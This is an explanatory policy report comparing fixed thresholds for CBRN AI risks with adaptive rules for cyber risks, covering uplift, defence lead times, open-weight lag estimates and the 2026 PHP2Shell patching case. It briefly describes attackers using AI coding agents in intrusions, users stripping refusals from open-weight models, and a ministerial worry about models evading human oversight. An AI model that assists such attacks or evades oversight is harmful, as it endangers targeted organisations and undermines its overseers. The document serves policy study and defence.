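# Fixed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear AI risks, and adaptive rules for cyber risks

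## Fixed thresholds, adaptive rules and the AI risks they address

Fixed thresholds and adaptive rules are two ways of limiting the harm that people can do with advanced AI models. A fixed threshold, or bright line, is a limit that a government or company sets in advance, along with the response that follows if a model crosses it. The response does not depend on the individual case. Adaptive rules are requirements that the government or company keeps revising in light of new evidence about what models can do, how attackers use them and how well defences hold.

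One view in AI policy is that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks need fixed thresholds and cyber risks need adaptive rules, because defences against them develop at different speeds. Vaccines, protective equipment and other physical defences take years to build, so the limit has to be in place before the danger arrives. Software companies can often repair a flaw in days or weeks, so the rules can be adjusted as flaws are repaired.

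### CBRN misuse and cyber misuse

CBRN misuse means using an AI model to develop, obtain or use a weapon that works through toxic chemicals, germs, radioactive material or a nuclear explosion. AI companies worry most about wider access to such weapons. For example, a model might give a small group with little money and little scientific training the kind of specialist help with a known chemical weapon that once only a well-funded state could get. Such scenarios shape the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

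Cyber misuse means using a model to attack computer systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in a single month of early 2025. The agent broke into networks, copied sensitive data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. By November of that year, Anthropic had found a state-backed espionage group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People who write rules for cyber risks can therefore study real attacks, while those who write rules for CBRN risks have to rely much more on scenarios and expert judgement.

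Developers cannot remove the dangerous capabilities from a model in either domain without losing useful ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) starts from the premise that the biological skill that may speed up the search for new treatments may also lower the barriers to creating a biological threat. Any limit on that skill therefore also holds back medical research, and limits on cyber skills hold back defensive work.

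*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with the other tools available. A model that only repeats what a search engine already offers provides roughly no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Safeguards* are the measures that keep a model's dangerous abilities from attackers: training the model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, checking who they are, and protecting its weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then remove the refusals, and the developer cannot withdraw the release.

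### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model must have added safeguards or restrictions. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood or amount of harm. The distinction comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). With biological weapons, for example, a model can cross one threshold without crossing the other.

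Suppose a company adopts a capability threshold that bars it from releasing a model without extra safeguards if the model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Suppose it also adopts a risk threshold that bars any release that would raise the chance of a malicious actor acquiring such a weapon by more than 0.01%, a figure that Koessler and colleagues use purely as an illustration. If testers find that a new model can give the instructions, it has crossed the capability threshold regardless of who will use it. The added risk, however, depends on how the company releases the model. It may stay below 0.01% if the company offers the model only to a few dozen laboratories whose staff it has vetted, but may go far above that if the company publishes the weights.

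Koessler and colleagues list a model's capabilities as one factor in risk, along with the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Stockpiling vaccines or repairing software lowers the risk from a model without changing its capabilities. An argument based on slow defence is therefore mainly about risk, and using it to set a capability threshold requires an assumption about the state of defences when a model reaches that threshold.

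Other industries state risk thresholds in numbers. American aviation authorities want failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. They can do so because engineers have long records of how parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Their advice is a compromise: companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where the capability thresholds belong, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which testers can check. (Some regulators also use the amount of computation that went into training a model. That is a cruder stand-in again, useful mostly for picking out models that deserve a closer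 look.)

### How thresholds entered AI policy

The first company policies of this kind appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR wrote an early primer on the idea. Governments took it up at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates.

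Under the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agrees to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company agrees not to develop or deploy the model at all. Companies may define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The same commitments apply to every severe risk and do not treat CBRN weapons and cyberattacks separately.

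A day later, representatives of 27 countries and the European Union said in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that they planned to identify their own thresholds, with proposals to follow before the next summit in France. Their examples of severe risk were more selective. They included help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, but not cyberattacks.

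In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found no single authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds, and the ones in use were mostly written by companies for themselves. One developer, xAI, had set thresholds only for CBRN risks and relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber risks. Most companies chose capability thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They have been much vaguer about the risk that those thresholds are meant to limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 company frameworks against the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

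### Specific rules and general standards

Long before AI, lawyers debated a similar choice between specific rules and general standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and uses the word "principle" for what others call a standard. Its example of a rule is that developers must evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and its example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure.

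Rules are predictable and easy to check. A driver knows the speed limit before setting out, and a speed camera can show whether she kept to it. Enforcement costs less because officials have few hard cases to decide, and everyone formally gets the same treatment. But whoever drafts a rule must already know what good behaviour looks like. Rules also become outdated quickly in a fast-changing field, and they encourage box-ticking and even cheating, as in the Volkswagen diesel emissions case that Schuett and colleagues cite.

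Standards adjust to new facts. Under a standard, a regulator can require reasonable care before anyone knows which precautions work, and can expect better precautions once someone invents them, without new legislation. Companies have a reason to look for new safety measures instead of doing only the listed minimum. But they are less certain what the law requires, and regulators face more expensive disputes and have more room to be arbitrary.

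Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum and make it separately for each requirement. The right balance can also change over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but shifted towards principles from the 1990s, once it had become clear that the detail was burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. For frontier AI, the chapter recommends moving the other way, starting with mostly principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. It argues that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators know less than developers. These reasons concern the state of knowledge, not how long it takes to make a vaccine.

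A fixed threshold is a kind of rule, but an adaptive approach differs slightly from a standard. A standard's text stays the same while its application varies from case to case, whereas an adaptive approach changes the requirements themselves. Those requirements can still be detailed. For example, a regulator could publish a precise list of mandatory tests and replace it every six months. However, outsiders lose a stable basis for comparison. Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks whose commitments had become weaker in revision without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an observer cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

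### Four claims that often travel together

People who want CBRN risks handled differently may be arguing that the limit should come earlier, be set in advance, be stricter, or differ by domain. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Whether to set a limit earlier depends on two lengths of time. *Defence lead time* runs from the decision to build or repair a defence until it protects most of those who need it. The *adaptation buffer* runs from the first demonstration of a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. If the lead time is longer than the buffer, a government that waits for the demonstration will start work on the defence too late. An early limit need not be permanent, however. A company could add safeguards at the first ambiguous test result and drop them if better tests find no dangerous capability.

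Fixing a threshold in advance limits who can reconsider it and when. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a written limit makes that harder. The Frontier Model Forum adds that thresholds set before development give everyone time to deal with hazards before they materialise. Neither reason applies only to CBRN weapons. The Forum names advanced cyber risks alongside CBRN risks as ones that may take significant resources and lead time to address.

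A threshold based on uplift stays fixed only if uplift is measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023. If the baseline is whatever is available today, the danger the threshold permits can grow while its wording stays the same, because each new model adds a little uplift and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also sees a drawback in a fixed baseline, because a careful developer may hold back while less careful rivals release similar models anyway.

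A limit is stricter if it allows less danger, whether it is fixed or adaptive. Tougher safeguards for CBRN risks don't prove that anyone has applied a stricter principle to them. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds can use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for cyber and CBRN risks. A regulator could therefore set one number for both. If a biological attack were likely to cause larger losses than a cyberattack, or the defences against it were weaker, a model with biological skills would already need stronger safeguards to stay within that limit.

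Using fixed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and adaptive rules for cyber risks assumes that the form of regulation should change at the boundary between the two domains. An average difference between the domains is not enough to justify this. If some software takes years to repair, or some physical defences are already in place, then a rule based on the speed of defence would treat risks within the same domain differently.

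The events of 2026 best illustrate the case for treating cyber and biological risks differently. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and gave certain defenders a private version, a practice called staged access. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe how Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to find and patch flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. (A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, but it protects a system only once someone installs it.) Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that these defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. The same head start would achieve little against a biological threat, because vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment take a long time to prepare.

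Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments should prepare biological defences ahead of time, through measures such as pathogen surveillance and stores of protective equipment. Their case for acting earlier concerns defences at least as much as models. They do not derive a bright line from it, and they warn against arbitrary licensing of new models. An argument from slow defences to a fixed and separate limit for CBRN needs further steps, each of which could fail. It would have to show that slow physical defence justifies treating CBRN risks differently from cyber risks, and then establish whether the limit should be earlier, more rigid, stricter, or all three.

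## Why the time needed to build defences matters

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Several research teams disagreed and published similar models. They used arguments from computer security that attackers could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders could only prepare for an attack they had studied. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is less likely to help defenders than publishing software flaws, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are harder to repair than code.

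### When published knowledge helps defenders

Publication matters most to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have made the discovery anyway, or who cannot use what they read. The width of the zone depends on what researchers publish. A paper that describes an idea leaves readers to turn it into something that works. Code removes much of that labour, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model. An AI agent presumably widens the zone further, since it can do part of the labour itself.

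The effect on defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Most of the contrast that Shevlane and Dafoe draw between fields comes from the last two factors.

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well discover one that researchers keep secret. This supports the usual practice in computer security of warning the software's maker, allowing time for a patch and then publishing the flaw.

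Publishing knowledge about how to make pathogens, by contrast, can help attackers more than defenders. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and if a new virus were equally hard to vaccinate against, publishing how to make it would help attackers and leave defenders with little they could do. But Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication may be right if researchers could develop an effective treatment in a reasonable time. Their test therefore depends on whether a defence can be developed, and a biological topic can pass it. Nuclear engineering fails more clearly, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design a better bunker.

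Some of their examples fit neither category. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. In another example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, for which no patch exists. Much of what people call cyber risk depends on habits like this.

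The case for software has also weakened since 2020. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that an open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users.

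### Offence-dominant technology and adaptation buffers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the balance between attackers and defenders to decide who should have a technology. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers (is "offence-dominant") and could cause a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider biology offence-dominant because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. They say the same of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Operators sometimes leave their software unpatched for years or even decades because they cannot stop the system long enough to install a patch, their supplier has gone out of business, or their equipment works only with the old version. An attack on a grid can also burn out transformers, which can take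 years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast these systems with the Chrome browser, whose frequent updates can make it more resilient. Their distinction therefore separates some cyber risks from others, and groups attacks on power grids with biological risks.

They propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and encouraging AI companies to block malicious use. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, shares their worry about catastrophic attacks but doubts that such restrictions can last. The most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, which a government can watch. But the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly, and Toner thinks a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI puts the delay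 at a year or less. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner instead proposes treating the delay as a limited time to prepare, which she named the adaptation buffer. For cyber risks, governments could use it to help infrastructure operators rework their security, to get the newest AI into defensive tools, and to plan for recovery after a large attack. For biological risks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists only as a sketch. She also admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive at once.

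Toner applies the same strategy to both domains, whereas Leicht and Phillips-Robins distinguish between the time needed to repair software and the time needed to build biological defences. They argue that the United States will not be able to build resilience to biological weapons after developing the models that make such weapons easier to produce. They tentatively suggest that a few weeks' head start may be enough for software, but this applies to firms like Mozilla, which can change their own code and send the update to users. It does not cover a water utility that runs someone else's software on 20-year-old equipment.

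### Calculating the exposed time

A short formula shows how these arguments fit together. Let *L* be the defence lead time, *B* the adaptation buffer, and *W* the head start, meaning the time for which people had already been working on the defence when the dangerous capability first appeared. If the capability appears on day zero, defenders finish their work *L − W* later. Attackers get the capability after *B*. The period in which attackers have the capability and most of their targets lack protection is therefore:

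exposed time = max(0, *L − B − W*)

The "max" only prevents a negative answer when defenders finish early.

This example uses illustrative numbers, with a buffer of eight months and no head start. If defenders need three months to repair widely used software, they finish five months before attackers get the capability, so the exposed time is zero. If the owners of old industrial systems need 24 months, the exposed time is 24 − 8 = 16 months. If physical defences against a biological attack take 36 months, the exposed time is 28 months.

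On these numbers, old industrial systems are closer in exposed time to biological defences (12 months apart) than to ordinary software (16 months apart). A regulator who sorted risks by exposed time would therefore group the industrial systems with the pathogens, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The example cannot show how many systems are slow to repair, because that requires measured patching times.

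Exposed time does not measure harm. Sixteen months of vulnerable water plants could do more harm than 28 months without a vaccine, or far less, depending on how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill. The formula also assumes that protection arrives all at once, but in practice some plants would be safe after a month and others never would be.

*L* is infinite if nobody knows how to build an adequate defence, which Shevlane and Dafoe say is the case for nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States invested heavily in a missile shield during the Cold War but failed to build one. A longer buffer then delays the exposed time but can never eliminate it, and a head start on the defence achieves nothing. There are good reasons to stop AI models from helping people build nuclear weapons, but the time needed to build defences is not one of them. The argument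 from lead time works best for threats whose defences are possible but slow to build.

### How long the buffer is now

Because attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards, the lag between these models and the most advanced closed ones is a common estimate of the buffer. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to eight months.

The eight-month figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on a broad set of abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same model 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It was four months behind on the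 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Other tests give different results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October result for the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found a shorter lag, averaging four months between January and May 2026. CAISI (2026) instead found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, matching a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Because these estimates differ so much, no policy should depend on knowing the buffer to within a month or two.

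The newest estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models on a general index. It found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

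The table below applies four of these estimates to the three illustrative lead times, again with no head start. All figures are in months.

| Buffer | Basis for the estimate | Exposed time if *L* = 3 | Exposed time if *L* = 24 | Exposed time if *L* = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | CAISI, broad abilities | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 | Barry, low end for cybersecurity | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | Epoch AI, average for general ability | 0 | 20 | 32 |
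| 2 | Raschka, lag on the day Kimi's weights came out | 1 | 22 | 34 |

Cutting the buffer from eight months to two lengthens the longest period of exposure by about a fifth. The change matters more for ordinary software, where defenders go from finishing five months early to finishing a month late. The choice of estimate therefore affects the case for relying on quick repairs, but hardly affects the case for early biological preparation.

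Defenders need to know how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level, which requires a forecast. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, so the lags above are not quite what the formula needs.

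The number of months by which open models trail closed ones can differ from the time they need to reach the closed models' current level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete and finds open models 4.4 months behind. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, but the length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At that rate, open models would reach the closed models' current level in only about 3.1 months.

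A sudden jump at the frontier has the opposite effect. AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will match the advances that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, was still significantly behind the newest closed models on cybersecurity when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it.

For biological risks the buffer is even less certain. AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its cyber results. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses the general figure of about four months. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all of the test's dangerous biological questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Closed models' refusals may therefore keep a biological capability from attackers only until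 an open model catches up.

### Lengthening the buffer and starting sooner

A threshold can reduce the exposed time by restricting access, which lengthens *B*. Suppose every developer must keep the weights of any model that crosses the threshold private for a year longer than they otherwise would. The buffer in the original example grows from eight months to 20. The exposed time falls from 16 months to four for the old industrial systems, and from 28 to 16 for the biological defences.

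The buffer depends on every developer, because it ends as soon as anyone publishes a capable model. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier, while the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. On those figures, an American rule that delayed only American releases would add nothing to the buffer, since people could already download the Chinese model. The buffer can also end before any open release if attackers steal a closed model's weights or get around its safeguards.

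Starting the defensive work a year earlier has the same effect in the formula as restricting access for a year. But a threshold that takes effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability gives no head start, so *W* is zero. To increase *W*, a government or company has to set an earlier warning level that triggers defensive work. With a buffer of eight months and a lead time of 36, that work would have to start 28 months before the capability appeared to eliminate the exposed time.

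Building defences in time requires a forecast more than two years ahead, and even a good warning may not lead to action. Toner thought in 2025 that the ability to help novices create known pathogens was already clearly foreseeable, because OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of it. A three-year programme that started then would finish in 2028. A government can pay for vaccines or masks without first setting a limit on AI models. A warning level is useful mainly because it gives officials an agreed date to start.

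The head start can also be negative. If a company finds a dangerous capability internally and tells nobody for three months, *W* is −3 and the exposed time may be three months longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if nothing compels companies to report dangerous biological capabilities, executives who expect an arbitrary crackdown may hesitate to approach the government. A duty to report could therefore add several months of preparation, even if it restricted no model.

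Restricting access for an extra year shortens the time that targets are exposed only if vaccine makers, water companies and others use that year to build defences. Otherwise, attackers get the capability a year later and find the same targets unprotected.

### From an early limit to a fixed one

So far the formula supports an early limit, but not yet a fixed one.

The strongest reason for a fixed limit when defences are slow to build is that developers would have to hold back for a long time. In the illustrative biological case, restriction alone would have to keep the capability out of circulation for 28 months longer than it otherwise would be. A company that reconsidered its decision every quarter would do so nine times, each time with customers waiting and rivals releasing new models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the competition as fierce and note that leading laboratories have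 floated a coordinated slowdown while acknowledging that none of them can achieve it alone. A limit that the company cannot reopen by itself would protect it from that pressure. A three-month delay for software repairs needs much less protection, because the company has less time in which to give way.

Governments change their minds too. In early June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that decisions made in such a hurry are more likely to depend on thin evidence and political chance. Settled rules would have helped here, but the danger was cyberattack, so this is a reason for more predictable rules in both domains.

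Another reason for a firm limit is that some harm cannot be undone. A pathogen can spread from a small release to the whole world, and no one can bring back the people it kills. This is a stronger argument for treating biology separately than the fact that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. That fact applies to any dangerous open-weight model, and AISI raises it about models that are good at cyberattacks. It favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, because withheld weights can still be published later, but a developer can wait without promising never to reconsider.

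Poor measurement is a reason not to set a fixed threshold. When SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. Its results were strong but less conclusive on tasks where it had to act as an agent. GPT-5.5 would have crossed a fixed threshold of "expert level" on the knowledge tests, but the agent tasks would have left room for dispute. Because a fixed threshold forbids case-by-case weighing, the choice of test is very important, and whoever writes the rule may have to choose before anyone knows which test predicts real danger.

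A badly placed limit can lengthen the exposed time, because it may also slow vaccine research. If it adds 12 months to *B* but delays the vaccine by 12 months, the exposed time stays the same. Staged access reduces this delay by letting vetted researchers keep using the model, but someone has to decide who counts as vetted.

A limit based on lead times should change when those times change. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months in about a year, so a rule designed around the old figure would already allow too little time. Conversely, once a country has stockpiled enough masks and vaccines, *L* falls and the original reason for the restriction weakens.

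One compromise is to fix the response but not its duration. For example, a government could require developers to withhold the weights of any model above a certain biological capability until the country had stockpiled a set quantity of protective equipment. Developers would have no discretion, but officials would still have to decide which equipment counted and whether there was enough of it. Companies that wanted to release their models would lobby those officials.

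## How software flaws are repaired, and where repair is slow

The earlier example used an invented figure of three months for a software repair. A real repair from October 2026 took ten weeks, two years or longer, depending on which start and end dates are used.

PHP is a free programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server language is known, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, and researchers had reported a working attack ten weeks before the patches were released. At the end of October, much of the web still lacked the patch.

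Repairing a software flaw takes six steps. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They write a fix, test it and release it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has sped up discovery far more than installation.

### Discovery and private reporting

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a fault in how PHP handles running out of memory. A developer noticed it while fixing a finding from an outside security audit in 2024. The team suspected that an attacker could use the fault, but found no way to do so and turned to problems with clearer consequences. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit, this time with AI tools. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack.

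OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day. That is worrying because private reporting protects people only while attackers do not know about the flaw, and if two teams can find it on one day, a third may soon find it too. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

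AI has also made reports easier to write, and maintainers have to check them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for every published flaw (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real one. The team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service for approved defenders, to test claims and spot reports with the same cause. A person still tries to reproduce each report and decides how serious it is.

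### Writing and testing the fix

The PHP team devised several fixes for the memory fault, but each risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing the developers of many PHP extensions to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to help, and those who did had other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the security team is now changing its process so that a majority can decide.

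An AI model can draft code quickly, but that would not have settled whose websites to put at risk. The team made progress once Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had shown how dangerous the fault was. The foundation's security staff then made fixing it their top priority, and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They still needed ten weeks, part of which they spent coordinating with other companies.

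Automated tests can run new code on several operating systems, but no maintainer can try it on every website that relies on the old behaviour. Tests also don't guarantee that a fix is complete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left by an incomplete October fix. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path.

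Installing patches in a hurry can also break working systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages in the same week, 11 to 17 November, but those are not evidence about patching. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack.

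### Release and installation

Because a published patch can also help attackers, the PHP team and its partners tried to give the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. This went well until 20 October, when the flaws' official identifiers began circulating online. Someone also wrote on the forum Hacker News, in a post since deleted, that the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5 and could let an attacker take over a server.

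The patches came out the next day. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) says the release came a day early and was the work of a developer who had slept for four hours, although a bulletin from the PHP team after the leak gave the 21st as the planned date. Before the release, most site owners had nothing to install. The European Union's computer emergency team advised those who could not patch at once to consider disconnecting their sites from public networks. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that governments across Europe took servers offline, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Disconnecting a site takes only minutes or hours, but the site is unavailable until it is reconnected.

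Once the patches were out, server operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An AI agent could in principle answer those questions, but its owner would first have to give it access to the servers and then trust it to change them.

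Attackers move faster than most owners. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate that specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. In the PHP case, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass exploitation attempts by the morning after the release. Many of those attempts would have failed, but Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks on Firefox, also built from published fixes, suggest that working attacks are getting cheaper.

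Owners take much longer to install fixes. The UK government found in 2025 that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This is a rough measure of patching speed, because some firms without a policy update automatically and some with one fall behind. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. If attackers start within a day and owners take three months, most of the danger comes after the fix exists, and writing fixes faster would remove little of it.

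Even so, the PHP flaws did not immediately lead to a wave of successful attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, by the afternoon of 26 October, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had captured 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to favour attackers. But nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but then withdrew the claim.

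Early delivery to the large hosts probably helped. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit, but that protection may not last. The security firm Trail of Bits built but did not release an attack that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers under load. On 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline about a new exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet first five days are good evidence for coordinated disclosure, but weak evidence that slow patching is safe.

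### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations such as Google, which have large security teams and install fixes quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which depend on old software and have few security staff. In the UK figures they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

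Neglecting security can be a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers are scarce and prefer profitable targets, so a small firm with poor defences may never be attacked by one. Murphy and Stone argue that the gamble stops being reasonable as AI makes each additional attack cheaper, because small firms become worth attacking too. Attackers will also exploit flaws sooner, so a slow firm would still be too slow if it only matched the speed of today's best defenders.

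Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 theoretical result by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When attackers and defenders both invest little, extra investment by both mostly helps attackers, because each flaw they find is probably one that defenders have missed. When both invest heavily, it mostly helps defenders, who can eventually find every flaw in a system that stays the same. AI could therefore make Google safer and a local water company less safe. But real systems change, and even a security fix can introduce a new flaw.

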